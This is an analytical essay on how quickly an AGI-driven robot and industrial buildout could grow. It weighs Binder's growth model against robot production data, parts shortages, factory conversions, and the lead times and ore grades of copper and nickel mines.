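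Suppose a company makes 100 machines a year and already has 300 on order, while new orders start at 100 a year and double annually. It decides to double its capacity, which takes two years. By then it has delivered 200 machines and received about 430 more orders, leaving a backlog of about 530. Even at the doubled rate, a new customer would have to wait more than two and a half years, only slightly less than the three years at the start. To keep up, the company would have had to add more capacity and start building before the orders came in. Better AI forecasts could help, if the company trusted them enough to pay for the factory.

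**Paperwork.** Binder sets all regulatory and administrative time to zero. AI could fill in forms faster, but the zero is an assumption about what governments would allow, not an estimate of how long approval would take. Binder elsewhere expects regulation to slow the use of robots, so zero is best read as a limiting case.

Delays cost a company much more after a plant is built than before construction starts. A company that waits for a permit before ordering steel has little capital standing idle, and it can apply years ahead if it can foresee its needs. When an inspection or grid connection holds up a finished plant, everything in the plant is already paid for. With equipment lags of about five weeks, Binder's model gives a growth rate of 0.66 a year if the average lag for structures is six months, and 0.48 if it is two years. An extra year and a half of idle structures would thus lengthen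 the doubling time from under 13 months to about 17, a substantial slowdown, but growth would still be rapid.

Binder bases construction times on the fastest known projects and assumes prefabricated parts and robot crews that work around the clock. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days instead of the usual one to two years. According to Epoch AI, the Colossus supercomputer took 122 days to build, while data centres more typically take one to two years, and Meta's much larger Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years.

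Record construction times prove that large buildings can go up in months, but they are weaker evidence that all buildings could. The builders of a single urgent project can hire the best crews and buy whatever parts suppliers have in stock. If every project were equally urgent, the stock would run out. Robots would solve the shortage of crews sooner than the shortage of parts, so the average project would probably remain slower than the record for some time.

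Binder also accounts for the time it takes to bring new plants into full operation in 19 industries, including metals, chemicals, cement, chips and electric power, and assumes that AI could cut this time to about a third. Growth is 0.68 a year with a separate lag for each industry, close to the 0.66 with just one lag for structures and another for equipment. Factories, offices and other commercial buildings cause most of the slowdown because they make up about 36 percent of capital and take longer to build than most equipment. Faster construction would therefore raise growth more than faster delivery of machines.

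**Physical processes.** Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction in which the water becomes part of the material (Practical Engineering, 2025). Additives can change how fast it sets, and temperature and wind also affect the reaction. Binder's model keeps today's production times of two weeks for precast concrete parts and 30 to 60 days for drugs grown in living cells. But it cuts ordinary production cycles outside farming and forestry to a third of their current length, so making an advanced chip would take one month instead of three.

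Furnaces are slow to start because their linings contain water. HWI's *Schedule 4 Plus Rated LW Castables*, a set of instructions for one type of lining, requires installers to hold or lower the temperature if they see too much steam, because the pressure can break pieces off. But the delay depends partly on the material. Moody (2017), in *Alkaline Hydrolysis Resistant and Durable Refractory Linings for Fired Process Heaters*, describes patented linings that operators can heat without pauses or a separate drying stage. Those linings are for one kind of industrial heater, and other furnaces may not be able to start as quickly, but they suggest that engineers could shorten some delays that now seem physically unavoidable.

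These processes do not slow growth much when the economy doubles about once a year. If every piece of equipment had to wait three months for them, an economy that would otherwise double in eight months would take ten, and one that would otherwise double in 25 days would take 66 days. Physical processes are therefore a weaker objection to Binder's estimate of about a year than to doubling times of days or weeks, like those Davidson and Hadshar get by extending learning curves far into the future.

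## The first years of a robot buildout

The growth rates above apply to an economy that has already shifted its mix of industries towards machinery and construction. Most American industries serve consumers, so even if AGI could run every workplace tomorrow, the country would make too few machine tools to equip new factories and too little metal to build them. Growth would therefore start slowly and speed up as the mix changed.

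Binder shows the effect with a simple calculation. Suppose investors put a fraction *f* of the country's yearly output, *Y*, into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The sector's capital, *K*, grows at its own rate *g* and also receives *fY* from outside each year:

yearly increase in K = gK + fY

If the sector starts from nothing and needs *k* dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output, it matches the old economy, and so doubles total output, after

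T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f)

years. Because *f* is inside a logarithm, halving it adds at most one of the sector's own doubling times. The United States spends about 13 percent of GDP on physical capital, and if all of that went to the automated sector, Binder finds that total output would double in about five years. With only 0.1 percent, it would double in about twelve. Reluctant investors could therefore delay an industrial explosion by years, but would have trouble preventing one. The calculation is generous, however, because part of that 13 percent now pays for houses, and house builders cannot easily switch to making lathes.

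### Changing what the economy makes

Binder's fuller model tracks 71 sectors because a version with the 398 industries used for the long-run growth rate would take too long to solve. At each moment, a planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and where to add more. No sector can produce more than its installed equipment allows. The model holds household consumption at today's level so that living standards don't fall, and it also keeps net exports fixed.

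According to the turnpike theorem, a planner with enough time should first build up the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to the desired product only near the end, whether that product is electricity or shoes.

In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them relative to what fast growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which mainly supply electricity, are the slowest of the important sectors, because they are already large, which leaves less slack to redirect, and each extra unit of power requires a lot of equipment. Binder uses the growth of utilities to measure the growth of the whole economy, since every other sector needs energy.

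If plants run nearly around the clock and new equipment starts working immediately, utilities double their output in 2.4 years. The second doubling takes another 1.4 years and the third 1.1, close to the long-run pace. At today's operating hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years. Making labour free would shorten that by only about two months, so the price of robots accounts for little of the slow start.

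Construction delays and consumption both lengthen these times. The table shows Binder's results for plants running nearly around the clock.

| Largest share of output invested | Average construction lag | First doubling of utilities | Further time to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | none | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50 percent | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50 percent | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
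| 30 percent | none | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30 percent | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30 percent | 1 year | 6.7 years | over 3.3 years |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. Investing more than about 70 percent of output does not shorten the doubling time, because the sectors that make machines and buildings cannot expand faster.

The buildout could go more slowly than estimated, because investors may hesitate at first and robot crews will have to learn to build. It could also go faster, because industry will probably have shifted towards automation before AGI arrives. The starting point also depends on the country. China installed 59 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, so it would presumably have less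 rebuilding to do than the United States. A more serious weakness of the estimate is that dividing the economy into 71 sectors rather than 398 makes it even easier to miss a product whose output is slow to expand.

### Why scrapping buildings helps little

The United States owns roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals. A fast-growing economy would need relatively less of these, so converting them might be quicker than building from nothing. Binder tests this by letting the planner demolish any sector's capital and recover a fraction of its value as construction, machinery or electronics for use elsewhere.

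Even with an unrealistically high recovery rate, this brings the doubling of utilities forward by a few months at most. People are using most of the buildings, and the planner cannot take them away without lowering living standards. Even an empty house contains little that would help to build a steelworks. Postponing purchases of durable goods such as cars also makes a negligible difference, because they are less than 2 percent of consumption.

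Converting a car factory to make robots is more promising. It could provide more robots within a year or two, but it would hardly speed up growth in the electricity supply.

### How many robots industry makes now

In Binder's model, the number of robots rises from almost none to about 20 million in four years and to hundreds of millions in eight. Binder checks this against *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI that starts from real factories and parts. Denain and Rivière examine how fast production could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that human managers and workers run the buildout, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots.

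| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. More recent figures suggest growth is still fast. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 and forecasts over 50,000 for the year, about three times the 2025 total. Counterpoint's latest count, reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), is over 16,000 for the third quarter. Compared with the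 average quarter in the first half, that is a doubling about every eight months.

Other counts differ widely, probably because the definition of a humanoid varies. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 19,100. The head of a Chinese industry body claims that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the same period, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

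Companies' own forecasts call for even more caution. AgiBot, the largest maker, expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 units in 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). By September it had built 20,000 humanoids since its founding, according to the Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

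Few of these robots do industrial work. Counterpoint Research finds that over 60 percent went into entertainment, research and collecting training data, while 13 percent went into manufacturing and 5 percent into warehouses. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that humanoids in Chinese factories are still about half as efficient as people. Production of humanoids has therefore tripled in a year without the demand that capable robots would create.

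### What wartime production suggests

To estimate the effect of such demand, Denain and Rivière look at cases where a war suddenly led governments to want far more of a complex product. They compare how fast output grew each year before and after demand rose.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
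| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small video-guided drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the most comparable cases, the multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar increase would cut the doubling time to between 10 and 16 months for robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots, and to between five and eight months for quadrupeds.

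The study assumes that growth in humanoid robot production slows to a doubling every nine months, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. It also assumes that output reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and that the demand shock comes then. The wartime boost would raise the annual growth factor to between 3.5 and 5.5, and three years at those rates would bring output to roughly 10 to 30 million a year.

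This is probably too optimistic. Doubling a slow growth rate is easier than doubling a fast one, and of the six products, only American tanks were already growing quickly before the boost. None of the six grew by more than a factor of 4.65 a year afterwards. Synthetic rubber, the fastest case, took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with massive government funding. A robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than any of these products, so it might attract more money and effort. But wartime governments could order whole industries to switch production, and companies responding to high prices would not have that power.

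### Building and converting factories

New robot factories would take time to open, however strong the demand. Denain and Rivière estimate six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, compared with the usual 10 to 12, and two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. Ford, for example, converted a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

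The factories would not take an extraordinary amount of construction. They should produce about as many humanoids per square foot as car factories do cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 very large Tesla plants. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 construction workers could build these plants and that 40,000 to 120,000 people could run them.

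Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X in Fremont, California, in early May 2026 and is converting the space to build its humanoid robot, Optimus. Output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred in August, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. Managers want to make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually about 20,000. By late October, Tesla had installed most of a line designed for a million robots a year, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

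Installing the line has therefore taken about as long as the Epoch AI study would predict. Bringing it to full output will take much longer. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects to need at least another year, because parts of the design are still changing. The hands break, some custom gears may be unreliable, and Lambert reports that suppliers cannot maintain quality at high volume. In December, Musk estimated that large-scale production would come around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*.

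AGI might solve the design problems sooner, but engineers would still have to run robot hands and gears for months to find out whether they last. Much of this delay would occur only once, because other factories could copy a design that worked.

Tesla is also building a factory in Texas with a long-term target of 10 million robots a year, 20 times as many as the world's current supply of joint gears could support. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that workers had cleared the site by late March 2026 and put up most of the steel frame by September.

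### Precision reducers

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque, while a robot's knee has to move slowly and lift a heavy body. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that trades speed for torque. With a ratio of 100 to 1, the joint turns at a hundredth of the motor's speed with nearly 100 times the torque, since some is lost to friction. The gears have to fit together closely, because slight looseness at the shoulder becomes a much larger error at the fingertips.

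A humanoid usually needs 20 to 40 reducers. Denain and Rivière distinguish three main kinds. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs, cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and compact strain wave gears fit into wrists and fingers. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in the study needs six. It also needs four cycloidal reducers, of which the world makes about 2 million. Hence

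3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

This is about 30 times the output of 2025. It assumes that humanoid makers get every reducer, leaving none for the robotic arms that other factories would also want. Other parts would run short later. Current supplies of torque sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and those of servo motors for about 4.5 million. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful by comparison, though magnets and chips might not be.

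The study puts the supply of strain wave gears at about 12 million a year, enough for a million humanoids. That may be too high, because Chinese robots used only about 1.4 million in 2025, according to broker research summarised in 中财网's *人形机器人量产加速 绿的谐波龙头优势全面爆发* (2026), even though China installs more than half of the world's industrial robots. Unless most strain wave gears go into other machines, the supply of them could run out before that of planetary gears. Robots with very dexterous hands would make any shortage worse, since they could need three or more times as many reducers.

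Still, manufacturers can increase production of reducers much more easily than production of advanced chips, because reducers need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. The Chinese company Leaderdrive sold 425,000 strain wave gears in 2025, 72.5 percent more than the year before, while using only 68 percent of its capacity. EYOU Robot, a Shanghai maker of complete robot joints, sold 95,000 in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026, according to *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). At 20 to 40 joints per robot, a million would supply 25,000 to 50,000 humanoids.

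Denain and Rivière expect existing plans to at least quadruple reducer output by 2030. With a demand shock, they consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible, which would support 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. The shortage of reducers would therefore limit a buildout mainly in its first few years.

### What production could reach by 2030

The study's final estimates combine the limits on parts and factories. They give the annual production rate at the end of 2030, three years after the assumed shock. Factories would spend much of 2028 getting ready, so humanoid makers would have had only about two years of full-speed production by then.

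| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than those from the wartime comparison. They are also more convincing, because they rest on specific parts and building times. The assumed starting point of 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027 looks realistic too. The 16,000 produced in the third quarter of 2026 amount to 64,000 a year, and output would have to double only every ten months to reach 200,000. It is much less certain whether robots will be capable enough by then to cause the shock.

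Binder considers these numbers broadly comparable with the model's 20 million robots after four years. If humanoid output reached 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, the total built by the end of 2031 would be between 10 and 25 million. But Binder's robots would all work in the United States, while the Epoch AI study counts robots worldwide, so Binder's model requires a faster start than human-run factories would probably manage.

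### A billion humanoids a year

Much higher estimates assume that the car industry switches to robots. In Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the argument is based on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in all. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If half of the car industry's capacity by weight could be turned to robots, it would produce

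0.5 × 135 billion / 80 = about 840 million

robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and suggests that the conversion might take less than five years. Without it, even doubling every year from 10,000 robots would take 17 years. Todd guesses that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could make a buildout two to ten times faster than historical ones.

Weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to make. A billion humanoids of the kind in the Epoch AI study would require 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times the present supply. Car companies make gears in enormous numbers, and some of their plants could probably be adapted, but robot joints require greater precision. Todd acknowledges that some other input, such as a sensor, could run short. One commenter on the essay argued that robots, unlike cars, cannot tolerate loose fits, and expected the move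 from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

In the discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up* on the forum LessWrong, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a much faster guess of a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Production of combat aircraft in the Second World War seems to have risen tenfold in one or two years, then slowed to about a doubling a year. From this, Kokotajlo infers that people without superintelligence could raise robot output about tenfold a year if they treated robots as the key to winning a war. Starting from 50,000 robots a year, output would reach a billion a year in a little over four years, close to Todd's figure. The one-year guess also assumes that superintelligence could speed this up several times over.

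Kokotajlo calls these numbers wild guesses, and the fastest one is hard to reconcile with the building times. Going from 50,000 to a billion in a year takes more than 14 doublings, or one about every 25 days. Robots could not build new factories that quickly, so nearly all the increase would have to come from converting existing plants all at once. Conversion alone now takes six to ten months. Superintelligence might shorten that, but gear makers would have to multiply their output over the same months, using machine tools that other industries also wanted.

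A slower estimate in Cotra and Lee's debate is that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion practical robots. Even that would be rapid growth by ordinary standards. To go from 10,000 to a billion in 20 years, production would have to double every 14 months, which is about the rate projected in the Epoch AI study for mature types of robot after a demand shock.

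Todd puts Optimus's power use at about 0.3 kilowatts. At that rate, a billion robots working around the clock would use about 2,600 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than half of what the United States now generates. The factories and mines where they worked would need far more. If the car industry converted that quickly, robots would become plentiful years before the power stations in Binder's model had doubled their output.

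## Mines and refineries

Robots, factories and power stations are made largely of metal, so industrial output cannot keep doubling unless the supply of metal does too, or manufacturers use less metal per unit of output.

Copper follows a typical route from rock to metal. Geologists find a deposit and drill holes to measure it, engineers study whether a mine would be profitable, and the owner obtains permits and financing and builds the mine. The ore contains about 0.5 percent copper, so each tonne of metal requires about 200 tonnes of ore. A mill grinds the ore to powder and uses bubbles to float off the copper minerals, producing a concentrate of about 30 percent copper. A smelter melts the concentrate, and a refinery purifies the metal. Some mines instead dissolve the copper out of the ore with sulphuric acid and recover it with an electric current.

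### Where the sixteen years go

*Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) uses records from the data company S&P Global to break down the average lead time of 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023.

| Years, by main metal | Discovery, exploration and studies | Decision to build | Construction to start-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
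| Copper | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Nickel | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| Zinc | 11.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 15.8 |
| All mines | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |

Construction takes up about 15 percent of the time needed to open a mine, but a year of construction slows growth more than a year of any other stage because it ties up the most steel and machinery. Exploration is also expensive, and measuring a single deposit can cost over a billion dollars.

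More recent figures from S&P Global look worse. Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, gives an average lead time of 14 years for 203 operating mines, but nearly 30 years for 29 projects that have completed feasibility studies and not yet opened. Manalo describes the second figure as five times the lead time of the 1990s. Much of that contrast comes from the choice of sample. It includes only deposits discovered in 1990 or later, so a mine that opened in the 1990s cannot have taken more than ten years, while the unopened projects are mostly those that ran into trouble. This problem affects Manalo (2024) less because its comparison starts later. It found that the average rose from 12.7 years for mines that opened in 2005–2009 to 17.9 years for those that opened in 2020–2023.

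Some of the longest delays came from raising money. The owners of Bystrinskoye, a Russian copper mine, finished their feasibility study in 2011 but struggled to raise funds, and the mine did not open until 2018, 32 years after the discovery. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines started production 12 years after its studies ended, according to Manalo (2023). Metal would be scarce and valuable in an industrial explosion, so investors would probably fund good deposits sooner.

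A high copper price does not make permission easier to get, because the river near a mine matters just as much to the people who live beside it. Permits can take seven to ten years in the United States, but only about two in Canada and Australia. The Eagle nickel and copper mine in Michigan received its permit in 2007, little more than a year after its feasibility studies, but did not open until 2014. Geologists found the Resolution copper deposit in Arizona in 1995. The project cleared its main federal hurdles in March 2026, but it still needs state permits and the ore is a kilometre underground, so production may not start until the mid-2030s. Governments can also withdraw approval, as Ecuador did in October 2025 when it revoked the Loma Larga gold project's environmental licence four months after granting it.

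Bonakdarpour and colleagues estimate that the average lead time for American mines is almost 29 years. Their figure assumes that stalled projects with no start date will open in 2030. The US mining association, which has an interest in faster permits, supported the study. The fastest of the 127 mines took six years from discovery to production.

### Smelters have outgrown mines

Refining can expand faster than mining, at least in a country that already has the suppliers and the experience. The International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* estimates that refineries cost from 20 to over 150 percent more to build outside the leading producing country. Few companies elsewhere sell the specialised equipment. Even after it arrives, engineers often need a long time to adjust the process until the product is pure enough for batteries or chips.

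China's share of the world's copper smelting capacity rose from about 15 percent in 2005 to 50 percent in 2025, and the IEA attributes over 90 percent of global growth in that period to China. These figures imply that Chinese capacity grew about sixfold, doubling every seven to eight years. That is fast for a heavy industry, but far slower than an industrial explosion would require.

The smelters then ran short of ore. Mining companies normally pay smelters a fee to process their concentrate, but smelters now compete so hard for it that the benchmark fee for 2026 is zero. China has halted about 2 million tonnes of planned capacity, according to *Acid test* (2026), an article on the mining news site Mining.com. Smelters outside China use less than 70 percent of their capacity, against about 85 percent in China. If they had enough concentrate to match the Chinese rate, world output would rise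 by about a tenth without any new plants.

Nickel mining and refining both expanded quickly. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, and Chinese companies that had already built similar plants at home put up smelters there. Indonesia now produces about 60 percent of the world's nickel and accounts for nearly all recent growth in refined supply. Geology only partly explains this. Indonesia's ore lies near the surface and is easy to dig, but the Goro mine in New Caledonia has the same general type of ore and took 28 years to open, delayed by funding problems, changes of owner and local protests. Indonesia also had a government that wanted the plants, builders who knew the design and a large buyer nearby.

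Refineries also depend on cheap chemicals such as sulphuric acid. More than 15 percent of newly mined copper comes from the process that uses it. About half of the world's seaborne trade in sulphur, the raw material for the acid, passes through the Strait of Hormuz, which effectively closed in February 2026 during the conflict in the Middle East. China then stopped exporting the acid in May. *Acid test* reports that some copper producers had only 30 to 60 days of supplies left. An automated economy could build more acid plants, but most sulphur now comes from cleaning oil and gas, so a switch to solar or nuclear power would also require a new source of sulphur.

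### The cost of poorer ore

As miners use up the best deposits, they have to dig and grind more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder assumes that the cost of mining rises in inverse proportion to the ore grade, which is the share of wanted metal in the rock:

mining cost per tonne of metal ∝ 1 / ore grade

A tonne of copper requires 204 tonnes of ore at a grade of 0.49 percent, about the average for the world's copper resources, and 400 tonnes at 0.25 percent. The cost of mining and milling therefore roughly doubles at the lower grade, but smelting costs the same because the mill produces the same concentrate from either ore.

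Studies that Binder cites found both weaker and stronger effects than this rule predicts. Across 34 metals, Fizaine and Court found that halving the ore grade raises energy use in the whole supply chain by only about 50 percent, because the energy needed for smelting rises less. For mining and milling alone, Koppelaar and Koppelaar found that energy use rises somewhat faster than the rule predicts as grades fall, because mills have to grind poor ore more finely.

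Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling the world's buildings and equipment would therefore take roughly another 800 million tonnes. Binder estimates how poor the last of that ore would be, and how much more equipment than today miners would need per tonne of metal.

| Size of economy | Grade of the last copper ore | Equipment per tonne, copper | Equipment per tonne, nickel |
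|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.49% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 | possibly under 4, with seabed mining |

Binder warns that the copper estimate probably doesn't hold for the last row. Conventional mills work only down to a grade of about 0.2 percent. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner proposed a limit near 0.1 percent, known as the mineralogical barrier. Above that grade, copper forms separate mineral grains that a mill can float off, but below it, individual copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock. Extracting them requires destroying the rock chemically, which takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

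An economy ten times the size of today's, with the same amount of copper per unit of output, would contain about 8 billion tonnes of copper. Binder puts the world's total copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion tonnes. The larger economy would therefore have to use less copper per unit of output.

Aluminium could replace much of the copper. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large as those with copper. Aluminium makes up roughly 8 percent of the Earth's crust, so the main constraint is the electricity for smelting, 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. Smelting enough aluminium cable to replace a year's copper output of 23 million tonnes would take about 170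 terawatt-hours, or some 4 percent of American electricity generation.

Iron poses even less of a problem. The best iron ores are only about twice as rich as the worst in use, and Binder finds that a tenfold increase in extraction would raise the equipment needed per tonne by at most 40 percent. Skinner's barrier does not apply to iron or aluminium, because both are so common that their grades decline gradually. Miners would have to move to poor ore sooner for nickel, because less than 2 percent of it is in the richest tenth of deposits, compared with 15 to 20 percent for iron and zinc.

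Putting these costs into the input-output model lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, from 0.79 to 0.77. That adds little more than a week to a doubling time of ten and a half months. The effect is so small because mining makes up only about 4 percent of the supply chain for new equipment, and most of the metal is iron. (Oil and gas, which matter much more, belong with energy.)

However, factors other than ore grade also make mines expensive. Average copper grades have fallen 40 percent since 1991, which by Binder's rule should have raised the equipment needed per tonne by about two-thirds. *Acid test* reports that the capital cost of expanding existing copper mines has risen by 65 percent since 2020 alone. Wages and general inflation may account for part of that rise, and robots would reduce wage costs, but a rule based only on ore grade clearly leaves out other causes. Still,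 Binder's estimate could be several times too low without changing the conclusion about steady growth.

### Opening mines in time

The 0.02 figure compares two economies that are already growing steadily. It includes the extra trucks and mills that poorer ore requires, but not the time it takes to open a mine. For equipment that makes up 4 percent of all capital, a two-year delay stretches an eight-month doubling time to ten months, and a ten-year delay stretches it to 22 months. Mines could therefore slow growth a little or a lot, depending on whether the economy has to wait only for construction or for exploration as well.

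At first, industrial growth after AGI could mostly proceed without new exploration. Geologists have already identified about 2.1 billion tonnes of copper, enough for about six years if output doubled every year from today's level. They have measured many of these deposits only roughly, but miners would still have many places to start digging.

Getting enough mines under construction would be harder. If a copper mine takes 2.4 years to build and output doubles every year, companies must have more than four times as much capacity under construction as in operation. They are building too little even for ordinary growth. The IEA expects existing and announced mines to fall about 25 percent short of the world's copper needs in 2035. Mines also run out. The Deep Dive's *IEA Warns Copper Supply to Face 30% Deficit by 2035* summarises the agency's 2025 projections, in which output peaks at about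 24 million tonnes a year around 2028 and falls below 19 million by 2035. New mines would have to make up for that decline before they could increase total output.

This makes the start of Binder's buildout look too fast, because American metals output doubles within months in the model. Steelworks and foundries could run longer hours or melt more scrap, but many large mines already work day and night in shifts. (Binder's estimates for plants that never stop assume that mines now operate 46 hours a week. That is a miner's working week, not a mine's.)

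AI could probably save the most time before construction. It could search old surveys and drilling records for deposits that geologists missed, and investors are already putting more money into such tools. Exploration has room to improve, since copper discoveries have fallen from almost ten a year to between one and two over the past decade, according to figures in The Deep Dive. AI could also cut the time needed for studies and mine designs from years to weeks, and developers could order equipment before the studies are finished.

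Testing a deposit is harder to speed up. More drilling rigs would help, but drillers need results from the first holes to decide where to drill the next ones, and laboratories must test samples from across the deposit to find out how well the ore will separate. Planners could accept more risk to save time. If output doubled every year, having one mine in five fail because of bad geology might be a smaller loss than spending another two years on drilling.

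Robot construction crews could work at night, but space limits how many machines can work in one place. A shaft to ore a kilometre down has room for only a few at the bottom. Many more can work in an open pit, so builders would do better to start with shallow deposits, even if the ore were poorer. For a shallow, well-measured deposit with all its permits, one to two years from first digging to first metal seems plausible, compared with 2.4 years now.

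Chemical plants are less predictable. Nickel mines take 3.9 years to build and start up, perhaps because many of them include a plant that treats the ore with hot acid. Operators have to balance each stage of such a plant with the next, and impurities in real ore can upset a process that worked in the laboratory. AI could find faults faster than people, but it would still have to wait for material to pass through the plant to see whether a change had worked.

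Accidents can also remove capacity that takes years to restore. A mudflow hit Grasberg, a giant copper mine in Indonesia, in September 2025, and the mine will probably not recover fully until 2028. The mudflow and other disruptions, including a flood at the Kamoa-Kakula mine in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, reduced world copper production in 2025 by 1.5 million tonnes, or over 6 percent of mined supply. Better monitoring might prevent some of these accidents, but a mine that fills with mud still has to be dug out.

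### Higher prices, scrap and stockpiles

Until new mines open, industry could outbid other users for existing copper supplies. Copper makes up about 10 to 15 percent of the price of transformers and power cables, according to the IEA. If the price of copper tripled, this equipment would cost only 20 to 30 percent more, which a company building robot factories would pay. At that price, house builders would switch to plastic pipes, and cable makers to aluminium.

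The IEA calculates that recycling could reduce the need for new copper mines by 40 percent by 2050 if governments keep their energy and climate pledges, but scrap would contribute much less in a faster-growing economy. If products lasted ten years and output doubled every year, this year's scrap would come from goods made when output was about a thousandth of its current level. Stripping copper from buildings and machines still in use would not solve the problem, because doubling the economy would require another 800 million tonnes of copper on top of the 800 million already in use.

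A stockpile could meet demand for much of the time it takes to build a mine. The world uses almost 28 million tonnes of refined copper a year, which would cost nearly $380 billion at recent prices of about $13,500 a tonne. If demand doubled every year while production stayed the same, a stockpile of that size would last about 17 months. But somebody would have to accumulate it beforehand, in a market already short of copper. Stockpiles are more practical for metals that industry uses in small amounts. The IEA puts the net cost of stockpiling 11 high-risk materials, for all countries outside the dominant supplier, at less than $900 million a year.

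### Metal from the seabed

Potato-sized nodules rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt cover large parts of the deep ocean floor. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel, more than twice the reserves on land, and 230 million tonnes of copper. A collecting vehicle would suck up the nodules at a depth of four to six kilometres and pump them to a ship, without drilling or blasting. The nickel would last 73 years at today's rate of production, but less than six years if production doubled every year.

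Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) calls deep-sea mining "an activity never undertaken before". Binder regards regulation, not technology, as the main obstacle. That may be right, but machines that have never run for years under deep-sea pressure may well have unexpected problems.

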